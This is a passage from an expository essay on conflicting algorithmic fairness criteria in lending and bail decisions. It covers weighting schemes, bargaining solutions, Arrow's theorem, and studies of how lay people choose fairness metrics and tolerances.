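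Zehlike and colleagues' first experiment used 100,000 imaginary loan applicants. Members of the advantaged group were 5.3 times as likely to be creditworthy, but under the original scores they were 6,250 times as likely to get a loan. The table shows the results of giving all the weight to one condition and of weighting the conditions equally. The first column of figures shows the disadvantaged group's approval rate as a percentage of the advantaged group's.

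| Setting | Relative approval rate | False positive rate, advantaged | False positive rate, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 5.7% | 56% | 3% |
| Balance, applicants who are not creditworthy | 5.3% | 39% | 2% |
| Balance, creditworthy applicants | 7.7% | 92% | 7% |
| Equal mix | 9.7% | 56% | 6% |

All four settings were much better for the disadvantaged group than the original scores, and they raised overall accuracy from 85 percent to between 87 and 89 percent. But the equal mix produced a higher relative approval rate than any of the scores it combined, so mixing scores doesn't always produce an intermediate outcome. Even giving a criterion full weight doesn't guarantee that it holds. If applicants who are not creditworthy had the same distribution of scores in both groups, a common threshold would give equal false positive rates, but the actual rates were 39 and 2 percent.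 This is probably because step 5 has to treat everyone in a group with the same score alike, whether or not they are creditworthy.

On the COMPAS data, FAIM reclassified only a few defendants near the threshold. Both balance conditions and the equal mix labeled every defendant with a score of 5 as low risk. Zehlike and colleagues recommend abandoning the model, since there is little point in turning "random guessing into fair random guessing".

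Zehlike and colleagues also tested FAIM on 62,461 articles of clothing from the online shop Zalando, comparing well-known brands with less visible ones. The original ranking identified 24 percent of the relevant articles from well-known brands and 1 percent of those from less visible brands. Calibration raised these figures to 60 and 19 percent, which helped both groups but widened the gap. The equal mix gave 29 and 12 percent. In theory, a mix could make all three conditions worse, but they report that this never happened in their experiments.

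They argue that European law requires both accuracy and non-discrimination without specifying a metric. Lawyers usually handle conflicting rights by partly fulfilling each, and the law cannot require the impossible. The EU's AI Act sets both kinds of duty for high-risk systems such as credit scoring but doesn't explain how to trade them off. Deliberately balancing the criteria might therefore let a lender comply where neglecting one would not.

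For small or well-secured loans, Zehlike and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.50 for calibration, 0.35 for balance among people who would repay and 0.15 for balance among people who would default, because wrongly refusing a loan may then do more damage than a default. For large loans with little collateral, they would give more weight to balance among people who would default than among those who would repay. This is a sensible argument for the order of the weights, but not for choosing 0.35 over 0.25. A court deciding whether a disadvantage is proportionate would probably want to know how many people lose a loan, which the weights don't show.

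### Equal concession

van Nood and Yeomans (2021), in *Fairness as Equal Concession*, offer a moral principle for making such trade-offs. People who depend on an institution want different things from it, so most of them have to give something up. The arrangement is fair if their concessions are equal. This makes fairness a way of judging trade-offs between values, and not one more value to trade off.

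They take the idea from the philosopher Christopher McMahon. In *Reasonableness and Fairness*, McMahon defines a person's maximum as the most they could get from an arrangement if everyone else got only the minimum that makes taking part worthwhile. A person who accepts less than their maximum benefits the others, who should make equal concessions in return. People usually notice unequal concessions first and then try to correct them. An unequal division can still be fair on this view, for example if those who get more have worked harder and so given up more.

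van Nood and Yeomans add that past concessions count. Every patient who relies on an AI tool to diagnose skin cancer accepts that the tool fits their own case imperfectly. If its training images include few patients with dark skin, those patients give up much more reliability than white patients do, often after years of worse treatment by the health system. Similarly, if courts have treated black defendants too harshly for decades, sharing the burden equally from now on would leave the earlier imbalance uncorrected.

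Van Nood and Yeomans give no formula, and they think no formula could identify what people are conceding. Bargaining theory does have one. It measures a party's relative concession as

(best − actual) / (best − worst),

where "best" is the most the party could get and "worst" is what it would get without an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, named after the two researchers who proposed it in 1975, makes these shares equal and as small as possible. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) notes that people sometimes describe it as minimizing each player's relative concession. The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar principle, minimax relative concession, part of a theory of morality, and Petropoulos and colleagues count Gauthier among the solution's supporters. Van Nood and Yeomans build on McMahon instead.

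To apply the formula to lending, suppose one party wants separation and another wants predictive parity. The lender uses Policy 1 for group A and some mixture of Policies 1 and 2 for group B, so the options run from Policy 1 through Policy 3 to Policy 4. Each party's worst outcome is the one the other party likes best. Under Policy 3, the supporters of separation accept a gap of 0.05 when the worst is 0.10, a concession of 50 percent. The supporters of predictive parity accept a gap of 0.12 when the best is 0.05 and the worst is 0.17, a concession of 58 percent. If the lender instead uses Policy 2 for 54 percent of applicants in group B and Policy 1 for the rest, both parties concede 54 percent. The gaps are then 0.05 in error rates and 0.11 in predictive values.

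The formula has a big advantage over a weighted sum because changing the units of either gap does not affect the shares. Squaring both gaps does affect them, but it only raises the use of Policy 2 from 54 to 59 percent.

The result depends more on what counts as best and worst. If using Policy 2 for both groups were also an option, predictive parity could hold exactly, and the worst gap in error rates would be 0.15.

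| Concession by supporters of | Policy 1 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, without Policy 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | – |
| Predictive parity, without Policy 2 | 100% | 58% | 0% | – |
| Separation, with Policy 2 | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Predictive parity, with Policy 2 | 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% |

If Policy 2 is not an option, the largest concession is smaller under Policy 3 than under Policy 4. Adding Policy 2 reverses that order, and the largest concession is then 67 percent under Policy 4 and 70 percent under Policy 3. A party can therefore gain by getting an extreme option considered, even if nobody chooses it.

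The best-known alternative is the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the worst outcome. According to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), the Nash solution tends to react more strongly when one party has a bargaining advantage. In the lending example without Policy 2, it gives almost exactly the same mixture.

### Who makes the concessions?

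Separation and predictive parity can't make concessions themselves, but each can be treated as representing the people who care about it. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* cites Narayanan's point that decision-makers may care mostly about calibration, while the people they judge worry about being wrongly labeled high risk. But the match between criteria and people is loose, because a borrower in group B may want a fair chance of a loan and also want the lender not to approve people who can't repay.

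A compromise that requires equal concessions on two criteria can also affect two groups of people very unequally. The 54 percent mixture denies loans to about 16 creditworthy applicants and about 38 would-be defaulters in group B who would have received them under Policy 1. Nothing changes for group A, so all the concessions come from group B.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, do treat groups as the parties. They consider a single model that has to serve several groups, and measure how much of the possible improvement each group gets:

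(baseline error − actual error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the average for everyone, and the lowest achievable error is the lowest that a model designed only for that group could reach. Their rule maximizes the smallest of these shares, which again gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They show that other common methods also correspond to bargaining rules. Minimizing the error of the worst-off group is the Rawlsian rule, maximizing the smallest absolute gain is the egalitarian rule, and minimizing the largest shortfall from a group's best possible result is the equal-loss rule.

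The choice matters in an example that predicts North Dakota workers' incomes from their age. Non-white workers have about ten times as much to gain from a good model as white workers. The equal-loss rule gives non-white workers 82 percent of their possible improvement and white workers −74 percent, so predictions for white workers are worse than the simple default. Equalizing the shares gives both groups 57 percent. No group can end up worse than the default under this rule, which is a strong point in its favor.

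Han and colleagues remark that the parties could also be metrics. The mathematics allows this, but the moral argument doesn't carry over so easily. McMahon's minimum is what makes taking part worthwhile for a person, and a criterion such as separation gains nothing from taking part. The lender has to invent the worst outcome, and we have seen how much the result depends on it. Even when the parties are people, the formula compares only the share each concedes, so it treats a concession of half as equal for someone who pays slightly more interest and someone who goes to jail. It also ignores past concessions, which van Nood and Yeomans think are essential.

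### Combining rankings

Suppose we give up on measuring concessions and ask each criterion only for a ranking of the policies. Could a rule combine these rankings into one? In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a similar problem in voting has no solution. With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the voters' rankings are.
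- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the rule.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides.

In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden explore the analogy between combining voters' preferences and combining the respects in which one thing can be, say, fairer than another. If we replace voters with criteria, each rule discussed so far has to give something up. Discarding dominated options leaves the ranking incomplete, and strict priority lets one criterion decide. Majority voting among criteria can produce a cycle. If three criteria rank three systems XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. Relative concession breaks the third condition, because adding Policy 2 reversed the order of Policies 3 and 4.

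The analogy between criteria and voters is imperfect because voters deserve an equal say and criteria may not. If Hedden is right that only calibration matters for fairness, we should always let calibration decide. The arithmetic relationships between criteria also rule out some combinations of policy rankings.

A better way to avoid Arrow's problem is to use information about how the sizes of gaps compare across criteria. Amartya Sen showed that the problem remains if we know sizes for each voter separately but can't compare them across voters, and the same holds for criteria. With an exchange rate between criteria, a weighted sum meets the other conditions. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* similarly concludes that whether a good rule exists for combining people's welfare depends on what we can measure and compare, both across people and across dimensions of welfare.

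We can multiply metrics without an exchange rate if each has a meaningful zero, because changing a metric's units changes every option's product by the same factor. Multiplying the ratios for selection rates, false positive rates and predictive values gives 0.60 for Policy 1, 0.42 for Policy 3 and 0.22 for Policy 2. Multiplying the gaps instead would give absurd results, because a policy with a gap of zero on one criterion would get a perfect score however large its gaps were on the others.

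Some dimensions on which systems differ, such as how understandable their decisions are, may allow only a ranking, while others can be measured numerically. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss an impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya for such mixtures of scales. One of their examples is democracy, which depends on elections, turnout and civil liberties, among other things. They propose comparing across dimensions qualitatively, without first turning each one into a number.

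Better information helps us choose between conflicting criteria but doesn't make them compatible. Mashiat and colleagues compare their results to Arrow's theorem and note that economists who study fair allocation avoid Arrow's conclusion by using more information, but that this doesn't help if several differently normalized notions of fairness must all hold at once.

### Compromises that cannot be ranked

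We may not find an exchange rate that everyone has reason to accept. Suppose someone has thought carefully about Policies 1 and 2 and can't say which is fairer. If the two were equally fair, even a slight improvement to Policy 1, such as one more loan to a creditworthy applicant in group B, would make it fairer than Policy 2. But most people who were undecided would probably still be undecided after this change. So it seems that neither policy is fairer and they are not equally fair either.

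Some philosophers think such options have no ranking. Others think "fairer" is merely vague, as "bald" is, so there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable exchange rates. Both views lead to much the same practical advice. If no policy is fairest at every reasonable exchange rate, fairness does not settle the choice, and the lender can decide on other grounds, such as accuracy.

A decision-maker should still keep track of the policies it has rejected. A lender could switch from Policy 1 to Policy 2 because neither is fairer, and a year later switch for the same reason to a version of Policy 1 that refuses 20 more creditworthy applicants. Each switch looks acceptable, but together they replace Policy 1 with a plainly worse version of it.

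### Changing the decision

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* also describes ways to avoid some of these choices. An algorithm can decide some cases and pass the rest to a person. If the cases it keeps have equal base rates in both groups, it can satisfy all the criteria on those cases. Suppose the lender's algorithm keeps 500 applicants from each group, and 200 of each 500 are creditworthy. The loan officers then get the other 500 from each group, of whom 60 percent are creditworthy in group A and 20 percent in group B. The algorithm looks fair because the officers have the harder problem, with a base-rate gap of 40 percentage points, twice the original.

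A more radical option is to stop basing the decision on a prediction. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they are likely to do. Courts that followed this advice would not need to choose between calibration and equal error rates in sentencing. A lender can't do the same as easily, because it needs to know whether an applicant will repay.

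Like Green, Sandra Mayson thinks courts should respond to a high risk score with support instead of blame. The criteria still conflict, but a false positive then means someone gets help they didn't need, which is much less serious than a needless stay in jail. False negatives become more serious, because people who need help don't get it. The best compromise may therefore be quite different for a tool that assigns support than for one that decides who goes to jail, even if both use the same scores.

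## What people choose when asked

Every rule for choosing a compromise requires someone to decide which gaps count and how large they may be. Engineers and lawyers usually decide this. Researchers have also asked people without technical training, and the answers depend a great deal on how the question is asked.

### Lay people as auditors

*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 people with no AI expertise, 14 of whom had applied for a loan. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher, using an interactive tool to examine a model that had rated 200 people from the German credit data as good or bad risks. Participants chose the features, such as age or job, for which the model's results should be fair. They then picked a metric for each feature, set a tolerance, and ranked their choices again.

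The results cover only 26 of the 30 participants. The other four thought fairness meant judging people by their ability to repay and had no interest in comparing outcomes across groups. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of metrics, but it means the results reflect only people who were willing to compare groups.

The 26 participants chose an average of six features each. The most popular were gender, age and foreign-worker status, the three that experts usually check in these data. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which some thought should have nothing to do with credit. Together, the participants made 128 pairs of a feature and a metric.

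| Metric | What it checks | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Whether a person's result would change if only the feature changed | 31 |
| Custom metric | Whatever the participant specified | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rates among creditworthy people in each group | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Approval rates among people who are alike in a relevant respect, such as employment | 18 |
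| Consistency | Whether similar people get the same result | 18 |
| Equalized odds (separation) | Both error rates in each group | 10 |
| Demographic parity (independence) | Approval rates in each group | 0 |

Twenty participants used different metrics for different features. Most custom metrics combined existing ones. For gender, two people wanted both equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness, which can conflict. A lender that ignores gender passes the counterfactual test, but it may approve a smaller share of creditworthy women than of creditworthy men. If it lowers the threshold for women to fix this, some applicants' results will depend on their gender.

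To set the tolerances, the researchers asked, "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?" on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. The average answer was 6 percent for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2 percent for equalized odds by foreign-worker status. Most tolerances were below 6 percent, while experts often allow 10 or 20 percent. Tolerances for custom metrics ranged from 0.5 to 40 percent.

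Participants used these numbers as pass/fail thresholds, as instructed, but their reasons concerned how much unfairness to accept. Thirteen wanted to allow some unfairness. Some started at zero and relaxed their limit when they considered what was feasible, and people tolerated less unfairness where they expected more harm.

Luo and colleagues warn that the percentages may not be comparable across metrics. For counterfactual fairness, 5 percent means that up to 10 of the 200 applicants could get a different result if their age changed. For equal opportunity, it means that the approval rate for creditworthy women could be 5 points lower than for creditworthy men, a difference of three or four people if there are 70 such women. The researchers suggest putting all metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 but note that some custom metrics have no known maximum. Even where a common scale is possible, it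 would not solve the problem, because these two metrics already share one, from 0 to 100 percent.

Chance alone would also often produce gaps larger than these strict tolerances allow. If each group had 70 creditworthy applicants, each with an 80 percent chance of approval, the gap in approval rates would exceed 3.2 points about 60 percent of the time.

The question also didn't mention the drawbacks of a low tolerance. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much the same team, also left them out when it asked 18 lay people how large a gap between groups they would accept. The average answer was 9.3 points. Fifteen of the 18 set a limit that none of the three lending policies would meet on independence, separation and predictive parity at once. They might have answered differently if they had known that.

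### Choosing between imperfect models

In an older experiment, *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) made people choose between two models. They told 502 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, that a city wanted to use a model for bail decisions. One model treated black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another, and the other model did the reverse. Each pair of models involved two of four properties: accuracy, the share of defendants mistakenly denied bail, the share granted bail, and whether the model used race. Across the twelve versions of the comparison, some workers saw black defendants do worse and others saw white defendants do worse.

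The clearest result came from this pair, with figures partly taken from the COMPAS data:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the two groups | 79% and 53% | 61% in both |
| Mistakenly denied bail | 35% in both | 45% and 24% |

When black defendants did worse, 57 percent of workers preferred Model 1 and 18 percent preferred Model 2. When white defendants did worse, the figures were 54 and 15 percent. Harrison and colleagues think this preference may partly explain the anger about COMPAS, which had unequal false positive rates. But if the groups are equally large, Model 1 is also more accurate on average, at 66 percent compared with 61, so some workers may have preferred it for its accuracy.

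Workers also preferred equal rates of mistaken denial to equal rates of bail, by 47 to 16 percent, but only when white defendants did worse. In the nine other versions, workers had no clear preference, and at least 24 percent favored each side. In eight of the twelve versions, most workers preferred a human judge to either model.

The experiment can't show how much of one gap people would trade for another, because the sizes of the gaps never varied. It does show that people consider more than the gap when they judge fairness. About 39 percent of workers rated at least one model as largely unbiased but not fair. One explained that mistakenly denying bail to 35 percent of each group was still a high error rate. This worker would presumably also object to closing a gap by raising the error rate of the group that had the lower one.

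Later studies confirm the disagreement. In *EARN Fairness*, no two of the 18 participants set the same three tolerances for groups, subgroups and individuals. The later studies also partly confirm the concern about mistaken denials. The equivalent mistake in lending is refusing a creditworthy applicant, and the most popular ready-made group metric in the 2026 study was equal opportunity, which compares how often each group's creditworthy applicants are refused. Harrison's workers could choose only among properties of groups and the use of race, but in the later studies, people with more options often preferred to compare individuals.

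How predictions are presented matters too. Srivastava and colleagues had found that people preferred equal selection rates. Their participants saw pictures of ten people with a prediction for each, while Harrison's saw bar charts. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the pictures made selection rates easy to compare, because viewers only had to count, whereas comparing error rates took several steps.

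### Naming the price

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States and described the trade-off between removing bias and getting correct results. In one question, participants chose among four versions of a system, ranging from one that strongly favored one group but otherwise gave correct results to one that favored nobody but gave highly incorrect results.

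| Decision | Strong bias, otherwise correct | Moderate bias, slightly incorrect | Little or no bias, less correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Medical insurance | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| Mortgage | 43% | 32% | 25% |
| Hiring | 37% | 31% | 32% |

These people seem far more tolerant of unfairness than those who wanted gaps below 6 percent. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because someone can want very little unfairness and still reject a fairer system that gets most things wrong. "Strongly" and "highly" also have no numbers attached, so nobody can calculate from the answers how much accuracy people would give up for a given gain in fairness.

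The wording probably increased the tolerance. The favored group in the example was brunettes, and the researchers chose the word "favors" because harsher wording might have pushed people toward the socially acceptable answer. Some participants explained that favoring one group is better than marginalizing another. Bosri and colleagues point out that the consequences are much the same, since people who aren't favored have a worse chance of getting the job.

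The answers also changed with what people had to give up. In the hiring example, where the sensitive fact was a criminal record, 76 percent put fairness ahead of keeping employees from finding out whose sensitive data had trained the system. In the mortgage example, where the sensitive fact was membership of a minority, 60 percent put that privacy ahead of fairness. Some participants thought an employer ought to know about a criminal record anyway.

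### Gaps as signs of something else

Many people want to know why a gap exists before they judge it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people, most with some technical background, about a system that detects cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was right 88 percent of the time, and a model trained only on patients of Race B was right 78 percent of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems, which were right 88 percent of the time for both races, 83 percent for both, or 88 percent for Race A and 78 percent for Race B.

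When the separate models were equally accurate, participants thought equal accuracy was fairest. When the separate models differed by 10 points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. It even scored above the system that was 88 percent accurate for both races, which would have helped one race without hurting the other. The evidence for that last preference was weaker.

Participants apparently thought the separate models showed how hard each group was to diagnose. The preference for keeping the gap was clearest when the race with less training data had the more accurate model, since a shortage of data couldn't explain that gap. Participants may also have doubted that 88 percent accuracy for both groups was achievable. Either way, their view of a 10-point difference depended on the circumstances, as sceptics about fairness metrics would expect.

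People may not notice a fairness metric when a model is making decisions about them. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reports one experiment in which the model's fairness between groups had no reliable effect on how fair the people it judged thought it was.

People can also use a metric as a warning without understanding it. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard for a system that recommends vacancies. The dashboard shows four metrics and combines them into an overall fairness score, using weights that the user can change. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, but the median score on a test of what the numbers meant was 40 percent before they used the dashboard and 43 percent afterwards.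 How well participants thought they understood it depended on how familiar they already were with such metrics, not on their test scores.

Finding the lowest score on a screen takes much less understanding than choosing weights, which requires knowing what each metric measures. Verheyden and colleagues recommend checking people's understanding before higher-stakes decisions. In the 2026 credit study, the researchers judged understanding from what participants said as they worked, which is a weaker check than a test. Ten of the 26 participants changed their ranking of features after working with the metrics.

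### Negotiating a metric

Since people disagree, someone has to combine their answers. The *EARN Fairness* procedure (Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate) has the participants do this themselves. Each of the 18 participants first spent an hour alone with a tool that explains eight metrics, and named three favorites. The researchers then formed three teams of six, mixing people with different preferences, and gave each team an hour to agree on a metric that every member could accept, though one person didn't attend.

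The first team narrowed the list by voting until its members were split evenly between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After a long discussion, it decided to use the first for routine checks and the second when somebody complained. In the second team, everyone presented their favorites, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. It then agreed to check conditional statistical parity first and two individual metrics after that. The third team held a debate, which two members dominated, and put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

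All three teams therefore reached agreement by adding metrics. The agreement is encouraging, but the teams had an easier problem than a lender does. They negotiated over which metrics to use, not how much unfairness to accept on each, so nobody had to accept a larger gap on one metric to shrink the gap on another. The conflict would return as soon as an engineer tried to satisfy the whole list. The first team's solution is the most practical, because a group metric suits a routine audit and an individual one suits an appeal.

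Research on other group decisions gives reasons both to hold discussions and to be careful with them. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes people who rated public spaces alone and then in small groups. Discussion led some of them to reinterpret the criteria or revise their ratings, so the group's judgment wasn't just the average of its members' scores. The paper recommends recording any remaining disagreement and letting it limit how planners use the results. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), several participants wanted to vote again after hearing about other people's experiences, while others became surer of their original views.

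Enjoying a discussion also doesn't guarantee that it was a good one. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports on groups that divided money between charities while an AI system guided the conversation. Participants preferred having the facilitator, but it did not significantly increase consensus. It could also shift a group's decision without bringing members closer together. A lender that hires a facilitator may therefore influence the result even if every participant is satisfied.

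### What preferences can settle

Luo and colleagues want lay people and experts to decide as equals whom a system should protect, how, and to what extent. One argument for this is legitimacy, since people who have to live with a compromise have a claim to a say in it, and those who lose may find the result easier to accept if they were heard first. Another is that experts miss things. A team that checked only gender, age and foreign-worker status would not have learned that more than half of the participants were worried about telephone numbers.

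Harrison and colleagues are more cautious, and advise developers not to settle trade-offs by survey, because a choice backed by a bare majority would leave a large share of people unhappy. Asking people to choose between two models also leaves out the option of using neither, which many of the workers they surveyed would have preferred. They want data scientists to disclose their choices so that experts and the public can debate whether to use the model at all.

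The argument from legitimacy also depends on who is asked. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops at Kiva, a nonprofit through which people make small loans to borrowers around the world. The researchers asked participants what would indicate the highest level of fairness, a middle level and a failure. This is one of the few attempts to ask directly what a partial degree of fairness means. But all nine participants were Kiva employees. The researchers chose them because employees will decide what to change, which makes sense if the aim is a list of indicators for the organization to use. The workshops can't show that borrowers would accept the same middle level.

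Even a broader group would need careful selection. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that people's political views and personal experience affect which features they think are fair to use in bail decisions, and recommend considering both when choosing members of oversight bodies. Self-interest can also matter. One worker in Harrison's study chose a model because it was more accurate for white Americans, the worker's own group. Only ten of the 502 workers gave reasons that mentioned which group did worse, but others may have had such reasons without stating them.

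The most serious objection is that even an informed preference doesn't make a compromise fair. A team could agree unanimously on a policy that wrongs people who had no part in the decision. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that adopting the most popular choices could build a society's prejudices into the system, and they consider how to prevent this an open problem.

Defenders can reasonably reply that nobody has an independent test of fairness. Philosophers also start from judgments about cases, and they disagree as much as anyone. But this is a better reason to listen to people who know the facts and have heard the other side than to count survey answers. It also makes people's reasons at least as important as their votes.

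How much weight a preference deserves probably depends on the question. Someone who has been refused a loan knows better than any engineer what the refusal did to them, so their testimony can help establish how bad the harm was. They have no special knowledge of how bad a default is for somebody else, or of how many refusals would be justified to prevent one. Whether a policy stays within a given tolerance can be calculated, so preferences don't affect the answer.

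Most of these studies asked people about metrics, but people know much more about loans and jobs. A lender could instead ask applicants to choose between Policy 1 and Policy 3, explaining that Policy 3 refuses 15 more creditworthy people in group B and makes 35 fewer loans that end in default. By varying the two numbers, the lender could estimate how many defaults people would accept to avoid one wrongful refusal, and whether applicants from the two groups agree.
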